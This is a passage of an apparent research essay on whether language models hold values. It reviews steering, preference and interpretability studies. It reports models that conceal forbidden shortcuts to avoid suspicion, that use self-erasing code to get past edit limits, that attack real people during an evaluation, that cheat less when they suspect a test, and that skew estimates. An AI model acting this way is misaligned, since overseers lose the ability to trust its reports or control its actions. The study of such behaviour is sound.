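The random vector barely affected falsehoods or reward hacking, so general disruption does not explain those results. Disruption can't be ruled out for leaking, because the random vector changed that rate by 16 percentage points at the lower strength, as much as the grader vector did, and by 46 at the higher strength. It is a less likely explanation at the lower strength in a scenario where the model could bring about a man's death, because the grader vector changed the rate by 34 points and the random vector by 6.

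The reader also noticed that the prompts differed in both who graded the answer and what the grader rewarded. The script checked whether an answer was correct, while the person judged its overall quality. When the reader separated these differences, falsehoods and reward hacking depended mainly on who was grading, while the killing and leaking depended on what the grader rewarded. A vector named after one condition can therefore supply a second condition as well.

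The mask reading would apply if expecting a human reader normally restrained the model's behavior. The researchers tested this with another vector, made by comparing prompts that mentioned a human grader with prompts that mentioned no grader. Steering the model away from the human-grader end of this vector did not make it behave worse in the killing and leaking scenarios. This counts against the mask reading for those scenarios, although the researchers could not tell what the opposite of "a human is grading" represented in the model.

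Steering had broad side effects that did not form a simple pattern. Steering towards the automated grader made the model seek more power in text adventure games but deceive and manipulate less. In less certain results, steering towards the human grader increased flattery and also increased cheating on one set of impossible coding tasks. The researchers take the breadth of these effects as evidence that the model switches persona when it expects automatic grading. If ordinary prompts also cause the switch, it is part of the model's dispositions, even if it is strange.

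For falsehoods and reward hacking, the ordinary-condition reading has the best support. This counts somewhat against Qwen valuing* truthfulness, because someone who values truthfulness does not become less truthful when a machine grades the answers. But steering in the two opposite directions at the lower strength changed the TruthfulQA score by less than 5 percentage points. Also, a model that gives the answer it expects a quiz to reward may be like an exam candidate who writes what the examiner wants without trying to make anyone believe it.

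### Steering that leaves no trace in the text

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) switched the steering off before the model chose. For each of seven models, they built a valence vector, which separates good states from bad ones. They took the average activations for passages about contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity, and subtracted the average for passages about distress, frustration, weariness and dread.

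They then told the model that it was in one of two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and asked it to write a few sentences about its experience there. It did this six times for each zone. Finally, they asked which zone it would continue in. To measure its preference, they used the probabilities it gave to the two names:

margin = log(probability of steered zone) − log(probability of other zone)

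If the model gives the steered zone a 60% chance and the other zone a 40% chance, the margin is about 0.41. Equal chances give a margin of 0.

Berg and Kaiser found that positive steering while the model wrote about one zone led it to describe that zone more pleasantly and then choose it more often. The descriptions alone could explain the choices, so in their main test the model wrote everything without steering. They then had it process the finished text again, adding the vector only during the passages about one zone. The text was the same in every condition, and only the results the model stored from processing it differed.

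The stored results still affected the choice. In five of the seven models, the margin rose as the push became more positive. Random directions had much smaller effects, as did directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed. Most models could still repeat an earlier passage word for word, so the steering had not just disrupted their memory of the text.

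No model would meet exactly this condition in ordinary use, because the same text normally leaves the same stored results. But the more pleasant descriptions also made the model favour a zone without steering, so the steering seems to trigger an ordinary disposition in an unusual way. Similarly, pressing gently on a closed eye can make a person see patches of light, which reveals something about normal vision even though no light entered the eye. The altered-basis reading is also less plausible here than in the Qwen experiment, because nobody was steering the model when it chose.

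It is less clear what the disposition is. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that someone called Maya visited the zones. Steering these passages moved the model's own choice about as much as steering the passages about its own visits had (ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested). In another version, steering also changed the model's prediction for Sam, who had never been to either zone. The models seem to have stored something like "this is a good place" rather than "I felt good there". This fits a belief about the zone at least as well as a desire for a feeling.

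A separate experiment comes closer to the painkiller test, in which a model can act to change its own state. Berg and Kaiser gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, a tool that cancelled the steering. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under the strongest negative steering, 7% under random steering, and 4% to 5% under positive steering. It did not seek positive steering significantly more often than a model that had never received any. But the steering was active while the model decided whether to cancel it. The vector may have made the model more inclined to escape from anything, so the altered-basis reading remains a serious possibility.

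### A swing from 1% to 99%

The most dramatic steering result so far comes from Gilg and colleagues, who used a preference vector to swing Gemma's choices. The strongest vector they added was only 6% of the average size of the activations at the layer they steered.

Telling Gemma that it adores cheese also changes both its choices and the probe's output, so the vector probably does some of what an instruction does. But steering shifted choices about as much when one task was harmful and the other harmless, so it could make the default assistant choose harmful tasks that it normally avoids. This doesn't show that the assistant secretly preferred them. The altered-basis reading is the most plausible at these extremes, and the side effects support it, since Gilg and colleagues found that the same vector could overcome Gemma's refusals of harmful requests and suppress its warnings about ethical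 problems in long texts.

The size of the swing measures how much the vector influences Gemma's choice, not how strongly Gemma prefers anything. The researchers steered both tasks in each pair, in both orders, so the chance of choosing the steered task is 50% by design when the steering strength is zero.

Researchers could learn more about the unsteered model by finding the smallest push that reverses a particular choice. Suppose that steering simply adds to the difference in utility between two tasks:

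probability of choosing A over B = Φ(μ_A − μ_B + k·c)

Here c is the strength of the push and k is how much utility each unit of push adds. If a push of 0.01 adds 0.5, and the shopping assistant's dishonest sales plan starts 1.5 below its honest one, the two plans become equally likely at 0.03. If a push of 0.01 is enough to make them equally likely when the dishonest plan would sell ten times as many phones, the assistant's preference for honesty is weaker in that case. Steering would measure the preference the way weights on a balance measure an object. Researchers would first have to confirm that pushes add up in this way, using tasks whose utilities they had already measured from unsteered choices.

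We learn much less about a disposition when steering fails than when it works. The vector had little effect in the larger Qwen model, even though that model plainly has preferences among tasks, since it chooses between them consistently. Gilg and colleagues suggest that steering at a single layer may work differently in this model because it sends each token through only some parts of its network.

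### Whether the effects carry over to other tasks

Valuing honesty involves dispositions across many kinds of situation, so a steering vector that works in one setting may affect only a few of them. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested this with 36 traits of writing style in two small models. They built a vector for each trait from examples with and without it, and chose the layer and strength that worked best on short questions.

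Some traits were much easier to steer than others, even on those questions. Steering toward a formal tone or bullet points worked well in both models, but steering toward rhyme or screenplay format did not. Many vectors had weaker effects when the models wrote summaries and emails. The vector for writing in the second person transferred poorly, for example, although the one for tweet style had a stronger effect. Combining more vectors also weakened their effects and made the text less coherent.

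These are styles rather than values, and a person's style also changes between a summary and an email, so poor transfer does not show that a model lacks a stable disposition. But a researcher who found a lying vector using instructions to play a liar could not assume it would have the same effect on product pages or complaints. The problem with combined vectors also matters because values often compete. A researcher studying how the assistant weighs honesty against kindness could not safely add a vector for each and treat the result as a normal conflict between the two.

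### Controlling a value and being a value

A representationalist may think that Gemma's preference vector could be the preference itself, and not just evidence of it, because the vector varies with what Gemma prefers and changing it changes what Gemma chooses. A superficialist will reply that the vector helps to produce the preference and is therefore distinct from it. In the fever comparison, the vector would be more like an infection, which causes the fever, than a thermometer reading, which measures it.

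The experiments favour the superficialist against the simplest version of the claim, that the vector is the preference. If it were, removing it from Gemma would have removed the model's preferences, but almost all its choices stayed the same. Gilg and colleagues also found several perpendicular directions that track preferences, and they do not claim that their vector is the only one.

The vector's effect also depends on the rest of the system. In open-ended conversations, adding it made the evil persona more evil but did not make the default assistant evil. Berg and Kaiser found a similar dependence across stages of training. OLMo's base model had almost the same valence direction as the finished model, but the direction had little effect on the base model's choices. Most of that effect appeared when developers trained the model to favour the better of two replies.

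A careful representationalist can accept all this, because they already hold that a representation is a desire only if it works as a goal. The base model represented good and bad states but did not yet use those representations in choosing. This reply is fair, but it implies that no vector is a value by itself. The value would have to be a larger state that includes whatever connects the vector to the model's choices.

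Lewis's account of dispositions helps the representationalist less than it may seem to, because it requires a disposition to have some basis inside the object, but not any particular basis. A glass and a china cup can both be fragile even if different structures make them so, and two models could value truth in the same way with quite different activations.

Suppose researchers found the whole state that makes the shopping assistant truthful and replaced it with a different one that left all the assistant's dispositions unchanged. The two sides could still disagree about whether the assistant valued truth, because the experiment would show only that the dispositions had stayed the same while their basis changed, and both would already accept that.

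## How far a model's preferences reach

Gemma's preference vector predicts which tasks the model will choose, but people who value something do more than choose it. A man who always picks his old school from a list of good causes, but never gives it money, visits it or thinks of it when he makes a decision, doesn't value it much. For a superficialist, the most important evidence about what a model values is therefore how much of the dispositional profile the model matches, and in how many situations.

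### What breadth requires

Suppose the shopping assistant prefers honest sales plans to dishonest ones whenever a researcher offers it a pair. If it values truthfulness, this preference should also affect how much effort it makes, so it checks the product sheet when unsure instead of guessing. When it rejects a plan for being dishonest, it should give that as its reason. It should plan ahead, perhaps by asking the shop to correct a misleading page before customers read it. It should also behave similarly in settings unlike its training, such as a negotiation with a supplier's AI agent.

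Having the assistant choose between a thousand more pairs of sales plans would provide no evidence about how hard it works. The different kinds of evidence also have to support the same value. An assistant that chooses honest plans but works hardest on profitable ones partly fits the profile for valuing honesty and partly fits the one for valuing profit.

A lack of extra effort can also have an excuse, since an assistant that is already doing its best can't try harder.

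### Prizes for good writing

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. The post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes the same experiment. It covered seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, but not the leading models of the time, which would have cost too much to test.

They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to its choices, much as Gilg and colleagues did with tasks. Some outcomes were government policies, and others involved saving a number of lives of a particular species, nationality or religion. The utilities predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. Many of the preferences were unsurprising, such as saving elephants rather than cockroaches. But the models also rated people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable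 than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims as much more valuable than Christians. Developers presumably did not intend these preferences, and it would be alarming if they influenced what the models did.

Zhou and Ackerman then offered the outcomes as prizes. In one prompt, the model had to write an essay in favour of replacing street parking with bike lanes. If the judges chose its essay as best, a sponsor would pay for a conservation project expected to save 60 giant pandas. The other tasks were summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese to English. In each of 8,400 comparisons, the model did the same task twice, once for a prize from the top third of its ranking and once for a prize from the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not shown the prizes, judged which piece was better.

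| Comparison | How often the first piece won, excluding ties | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred prize against dispreferred prize | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Instruction to make a great effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) against "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

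Preferred prizes made no detectable difference to the models' writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Telling the models to try harder improved the writing in 25 of them.

If the models wrote better for prizes they preferred, the win rate should have risen as the gap in utility between the prizes widened. It showed no clear trend (slope 0.0040, 95% interval −0.0123 to 0.0203). Even a prize of saving 1,000 human lives did not improve the writing compared with a competition that had no stated prize.

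The models were not already doing their best. Pieces written for preferred prizes were no better than those written under the effort test's ordinary prompt (a win rate of 48.6%), and the effort instruction easily produced better ones. Letting the models reason before writing didn't change the result.

People have a good excuse for not working harder for a cause they value if they are already doing their best, like a conscientious translator who does equally careful work whichever charity receives the fee. The models didn't have this excuse, because a simple instruction could get more effort out of them than they gave even when told that lives depended on the result.

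The harmful prizes, such as funding for biological weapons designed to attack particular ethnic groups, show that outcomes can affect the models' writing. Even after the researchers removed outright refusals, the models wrote worse pieces for these prizes than for no prize. The models may have cared about preventing the harm, or post-training may have taught them to avoid such requests, making the poor writing a partial refusal. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* mentions a similar sign in the main experiment, where the preferred side won more often at the widest gaps in utility, but only for policies, and apparently because the models wrote badly for policies they disliked.

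Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the rankings are not desires that motivate models the way similar preferences might motivate an animal. Their evidence supports this well for effort on writing tasks. They also suggest assuming that these models have no desires until someone finds evidence that they do. One kind of disposition is not enough to support that conclusion, especially since other researchers have found preferences that affect what models do.

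### Did the models take the prizes seriously?

A reader of the post objected that a model can probably tell that the scenario is fake. If so, its lack of effort would be reasonable, because someone who would work hard to save real pandas has no reason to work hard for imaginary ones.

The post's author replied that the harmful prizes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing. The author added that when the models reasoned in writing, they rarely expressed suspicion and much more often seemed to take the competition at face value, according to two other models that read the reasoning.

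The first reply shows that the models read and responded to the prizes, but not that they believed in them. A person might refuse to write a persuasive essay for a bioweapons programme they knew was pretend, because they found the exercise distasteful. The second reply is more direct, though a model can doubt a scenario without writing its doubts down. A probe would be a good way to look inside the models, as the reader suggested. If activations showed that a model treated the competition as fiction, a superficialist would have a reason to excuse the missing effort, and researchers would need a more believable prize.

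Another reader pointed to *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that models' reports of how motivated they were agreed with their choices between tasks. The author replied that this study varied the task, while the prize experiment kept the task the same and varied only its consequences. A model that says it likes a task may also be predicting that it will do the task well. Gilg and colleagues also studied preferences between tasks, so the prize experiment does not rule out that those preferences affect effort.

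### Advice, estimates and persistence

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five leading models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations, then tested whether these rankings predicted what the models did in separate conversations.

When a user asked which of two recipients to support, the models' advice closely matched their own rankings, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. They were also more likely to refuse to advise on recipients they liked less. But advising someone to donate to X is very similar to stating a preference for X, so these results only slightly widen the range of behavior that the models' preferences are shown to affect.

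In a reading test, which was further from the original question, the researchers told the models that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear effect. In the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required tools, preferences made no detectable difference, though the test could have missed a small one.

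Slama and colleagues suggest that training a model to be helpful may suppress the influence of its preferences when it is doing a task for a user. This restraint would be present in nearly all of the model's use, so a superficialist should treat it as part of what the model values rather than as something that hides its real values.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that preferences reached further. In *Value Leakage*, they asked models factual questions whose answers would affect something the models might care about. In one experiment, a user wanted an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. Under a bet with a friend, the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted to some degree towards the side that would benefit the good cause.

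In one run, an estimate below 40 million would benefit the good cause. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows that it started at 54 million, then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest. A Qwen model, by contrast, wrote in its reasoning that it should aim for the good cause.

Other tests involved the company that made the model. When the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 rated the "AI bubble" as 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to burst than when the user was thinking of investing in other companies. OpenAI's GPT models showed no consistent bias of this kind.

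In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues asked models to send money with a tool that always failed. The number of attempts varied by recipient and correlated with how much the models said they liked a donation to that recipient (0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). This is evidence that preferences can affect effort, although the prize experiment alone might suggest otherwise.

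Preferences may mainly make a difference when a model reaches a clear decision, such as whether to try again, whether to refuse, or which estimate to settle on. Improving an essay takes many small changes, few of which look like a choice between two outcomes. To test this explanation, one could repeat the prize experiment and ask the model after each draft whether it wants to revise again. If the explanation is right, the model should choose more revisions when it prefers the prize.

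None of these experiments tests whether a model plans ahead for what it prefers. Even when there is nothing to plan, the preferences a model shows when questioned can fail to predict its choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to use such preferences to predict models' choices in the final rounds of games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the models' own monetary winnings.

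### Stated reasons and actual influences

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) explicitly apply Schwitzgebel's approach to language models. They ask whether a model's choices follow a stable pattern and whether the model can identify what influences those choices.

Freedman and Toni tested four models, each with and without extended reasoning. In one set of problems, the model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking it. Neither drug was better on every measure. The model also had to name the attribute that mattered most. Other problems concerned public policies and software.

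They then fitted a simple formula to each model's choices:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here p is the probability of choosing drug A. Each d is the difference between the two drugs on one attribute and ranges from −2 to 2. Each β is that attribute's weight, inferred from the model's past choices. β₀ accounts for any tendency to pick A regardless of the attributes.

Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety, 0.4 for durability and 0.3 for ease of use, and β₀ is 0. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and durability, one level worse on safety, and equal on ease of use. The total is 1.5 + 0.4 − 1.0 = 0.9, so the model should choose A about 71% of the time. Efficacy contributes most to that choice, so it is the decisive factor under the formula. If the model's stated reason is that durability mattered most, that reason doesn't match the formula.

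The formula correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. The attribute a model named matched the one the formula identified only 61.0% of the time, though this is still much better than naming one of the four at random. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never named it.

Some mismatches between the stated and inferred attributes are unimportant, because two attributes can matter almost equally. Mismatches occurred 42% of the time in the quarter of problems where the top two attributes were closest in importance, compared with 11% where the top two were furthest apart.

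In 314 cases where the formula and the model identified different attributes, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute's ratings from the problem and asked the model again. Removing the formula's attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. So the formula was usually the better guide to what influenced the choice, and it used no evidence from inside the model.

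Freedman and Toni call this a weak form of superficial belief that applies only to particular decisions. It could equally be a weak form of valuing, because if a model regularly chooses efficacy over safety, we can say equally well that it values efficacy more or that it believes efficacy matters more. A superficialist can accept that the model's stated reasons are sometimes wrong, as people's are. A bigger difficulty is that the choices are unstable. When the researchers repeated a problem or changed the order of the information, two answers agreed only about 73% of the time.

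### Whether trained values spread

Developers train models to behave well in a limited number of situations and hope the behaviour will carry over to others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this at Anthropic. Its main tests placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

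Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those used to test it. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained the ethical reasons for its behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1%.

Another set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, achieved the same result with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on these examples also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour, so two models with nearly the same score on the blackmail tests could differ in how well they behaved elsewhere.

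Models that Anthropic released showed a similar pattern. The company had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail tests, and the model almost never used blackmail in those tests. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A researcher who relied on the blackmail tests would have credited Sonnet 4.5 with a broader value than it had.

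Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act) and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives a less encouraging result. Midtraining is a stage between pre-training and post-training. The researchers gave one model about 230,000 documents in which AIs behaved well, gave another the same number in which AIs behaved badly, and gave a third neither. They then trained all three further in reasoning, but not in safety.

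On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models differed as expected. In more varied conversations, the first two behaved similarly on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs did better than the one that had read about well-behaved AIs.

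OpenAI's documents, like Anthropic's, explained why the AIs had acted as they did, so explaining the reasons for good behaviour does not seem to be enough to make values spread. It may matter more that many of Anthropic's documents described the character that the model itself was supposed to have, while OpenAI's were about AIs in general. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4 behaved much better in one dilemma when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name, which would fit this explanation. But the two companies also used different models and training methods, so comparing their results cannot show which difference mattered.

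Anthropic's later results have been mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception. The best methods also reduced the problems in longer conversations and on a test the agents had not used. They worked on larger models too, which shows that the methods are widely useful but not that any one model has a broad value. Anthropic notes that the researchers did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive training on other tasks.

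Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment rather than an experiment, but he leads a team that investigates such failures, and he wrote it seven months after the same company's more hopeful results.

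### Three verdicts on a patchy profile

A superficialist could describe a model with a patchy profile in three ways. The model's attitude might be a case of in-between valuing, where it isn't right to say either that the model values something or that it doesn't. The model might have several narrow values, each confined to certain settings. Or it might not have the value at all.

The second description needs some limits, or any habit would count as a narrow value. A narrow value covers few settings, but within them it has to include several kinds of disposition. For example, a chef might keep his kitchen spotless but live among dirty plates at home. At work he cleans without being asked, plans his day around it, explains why it matters and is annoyed when others don't bother, so he values cleanliness in his kitchen. Someone who says "clean" whenever a survey offers a choice between clean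 and dirty, but does nothing else about it, does not value cleanliness even in surveys.

The three verdicts lead to different predictions about the shopping assistant:

| Verdict | What researchers should find | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-between valuing* of truthfulness | Truthful and deceptive tendencies mixed together in the same kinds of situation | A clear boundary, with consistent honesty on one side and none on the other |
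| Several narrow values | In some settings, its choices, effort, reasons and plans all favour truth, but in others they do not | Honest choices without any honest effort or planning, even in the favourable settings |
| No value | Honest answers that depend on something else, such as the wording of a question or the risk of a complaint | Honesty that costs the assistant a sale when nobody would discover a lie |

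Schwitzgebel refuses to count desires, so on his view "several narrow values" describes the situations in which the model has certain dispositions, not separate items inside it. A superficialist can choose between this description and in-between valuing by asking which better predicts what the model will do next.

The preferences in these experiments differ in how far they reach. The rankings of nationalities and religions are closest to no value at all, because the models chose consistently but did not write any better for the outcomes they preferred. That conclusion could change if these rankings turned out to affect advice or refusals, as the rankings of donation recipients did. Preferences about donations look more like narrow values, since they influence recommendations, refusals and persistence. So does Claude's tendency to favour Anthropic, which Betley and colleagues also found in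 career advice and in the grading of other models' work. The grading bias disappeared when they told Claude to grade fairly, so the preference is easy to override even within grading.

The giraffe estimate is a plausible case of in-between valuing* of truthfulness. Claude looked for assumptions it could defend rather than immediately naming any number below the threshold, as it could have done if it were indifferent to the truth. But if it fully valued truthfulness, it would have stopped at its best estimate, or at least told the user that the donation had influenced its answer.

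The most important settings for testing a trained value are those the training did not cover. If a shop trains its assistant to be truthful in conversations about phones, researchers should also test it on laptops, refunds and negotiations with suppliers. An assistant that is honest only about phones may value truth about phones, but customers can't rely on what it tells them about laptops.

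## How much internal evidence should count

Internal evidence is most useful when the relevant behaviour is too rare to sample or the sample is unrepresentative. Few researchers will ever see what the shopping assistant does when a phone battery catches fire and only the customer knows. And if the assistant suspects that a customer is a researcher, its answers may be a poor guide to how it treats everyone else.

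For a superficialist, evidence from inside a model can outweigh all the behavior researchers have observed if it is a better guide to the dispositions they haven't observed. It can do so without being part of what the model's valuing consists of.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher thinks that an assistant is either generally honest or honest only under test. Experience with similar models suggests odds of 9 to 1 that it is generally honest, which leaves a 10% chance that it is honest only under test. Bayes' rule gives the odds after new evidence:

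new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if generally honest / probability if honest only under test)

The assistant now passes 500 honesty tests, all of which it recognises as tests. This result is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1, as they would after another 500 such passes.

Next, the researcher finds an internal sign, such as an activation pattern associated with concealment. Suppose this sign appears in 10% of generally honest models and 60% of those that are honest only under test. The sign is then six times as likely if the assistant is honest only under test, so the odds that it is generally honest fall to 9 to 6.

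| Evidence | Odds that it is generally honest | Chance that it is honest only under test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 500 passed tests | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| Passed tests and a sign twice as likely in a model honest only under test | 9 to 2 | 18% |
| Passed tests and a sign six times as likely | 9 to 6 | 40% |

The stronger sign could change what the shop should do, even though the assistant is probably still honest. Suppose keeping the assistant away from refunds would cost £20,000, and trusting it would cost £100,000 if it were honest only under test. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected cost of trusting it is £10,000, and at 18% it is about £18,000, so in both cases the shop should trust it. At 40%, the expected cost is £40,000, so the shop should keep it away from refunds.

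Not finding a sign is also evidence. If the researcher had looked for the stronger sign and not found it, the chance that the assistant is honest only when tested would have fallen from 10% to about 5%.

It is hard to establish that the sign is six times more likely, because researchers would need many models of both kinds and would have to know which were which. They can deliberately train models to deceive, but a sign that works on those may fail on a model that learned to deceive in some other way. Two related probes can also detect the same thing, so the second might add almost nothing. If the researcher treated them as independent and multiplied six by six, the chance would seem to be 80%.

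Behaviour in the right situations can quickly outweigh the internal sign. Suppose that an assistant honest only under test would lie in 2% of the conversations it takes to be real, and a generally honest one never would. If the researcher checks 100 such conversations and finds no lies, the probability that the assistant is honest only under test falls from 40% to about 8%. But if an assistant of that kind would lie in only one conversation in 100,000, finding no lies in 100 leaves the probability at almost exactly 40%. For lies that rare, researchers need many more conversations, a way to recreate the tempting situations, or evidence from inside the model.

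### Models that suspect a test

Leading models now often consider whether someone is testing them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In one test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts.

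A model that considers this possibility may still behave as it would anywhere else. So the 96% figure doesn't make passed tests worthless, but researchers need to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behavior.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment on one task. Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards) took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the task was chosen because the model cheated on it. But a researcher who always included that line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating on this task by a factor of nearly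 five.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the correct purpose of the test or an incorrect one shifted their success rates substantially, in opposite directions. A model that guesses the wrong purpose may do worse because it is attempting a different task from the one being tested.

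Researchers therefore have to find out what test awareness does in each model instead of marking every result down. Anthropic reported that 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2 contained internal signs connecting test awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company mainly for giving almost no estimate of what the model would have chosen if it hadn't suspected a test. The 43% might include transcripts in which the model refused a harmful request because it suspected a test, as well as ones in which it would have refused anyway but worded its refusal more carefully.

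Thinking that a situation is unreal can also be an excuse, and it might be one for the models that wrote no better when the prize was saving pandas. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

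This makes the excuse much weaker. Someone who valued other people's safety would want good reasons before concluding that nobody could get hurt. If a model tends to reach that conclusion on poor grounds whenever doing so lets it finish a task, that tendency counts against its valuing their safety. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

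### Inside Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) gives the most detailed published look inside a leading model during misbehaviour. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder and labelled each feature by the kind of text that activated it. They also trained a version of the model, which they call an activation verbaliser, to describe activations in ordinary language. The verbaliser can invent details, so they relied on it mainly when it mentioned the same idea repeatedly.

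In one episode, the model's instructions forbade it to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it ran too broad a search, and the results included the answer. The model submitted the number without disclosing how it had found it. It also widened the margin of error, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight."

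No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features associated with cheating and having privileged information became strongly active. When the model widened the range, features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion also became strongly active.

In another episode, the model got round a limit on which files it could edit by using code that then erased itself. A comment in the code explained the erasure innocently, as a way to keep later file comparisons tidy. But features for strategic manipulation were active during the clean-up, and the verbaliser's output described the clean-up as a way to avoid detection.

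In the database episode, the model's written reasoning already reveals the cover-up, so the internal evidence mostly confirms what the transcript shows. It adds that the search itself was probably innocent. The internal evidence adds more in the file-editing episode, because an observer with only the transcript could have believed the comment in the code. Both episodes support the equivalent of step 3 in the argument about the phone, that the model acted knowingly. They give less support to step 4, about what the model values, because people can knowingly break rules they care about.

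Some other findings are ambiguous. When the model searched a computer's memory for login details that nobody had given it, features for security risks were active, but Anthropic found no clear sign that the model represented the search as wrong. Another time, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them. A feature labelled as guilt over wrongdoing became active, although a bug had caused the problem and the model's solution was valid.

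Steering experiments showed that a feature's label can be misleading. Pushing the model strongly towards the feature for "unsafe and risky code" made it search for login details less often, because it stopped and refused more often. Pushing it away from the feature also reduced the searching, because the option no longer came up. The feature seems to represent both the risky idea and something bad about it, so it might be active both in a model about to take the risk and in one about to refuse. In the worked example, this means the feature's activity could be nearly as likely under either hypothesis.

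These episodes came from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions, and none in the final version. This rate doesn't show that the earlier versions almost fully valued openness, because most coding sessions give a model nothing to hide. The relevant rate is how often they covered up when they had something to hide, which nobody knows.

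Anthropic also looked for signs that the model had considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test. It found them in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, but in only seven of about 2,700 replies from ordinary coding work inside the company. The difference matters because a model can limit its honesty to tests only if it can tell them from real use.

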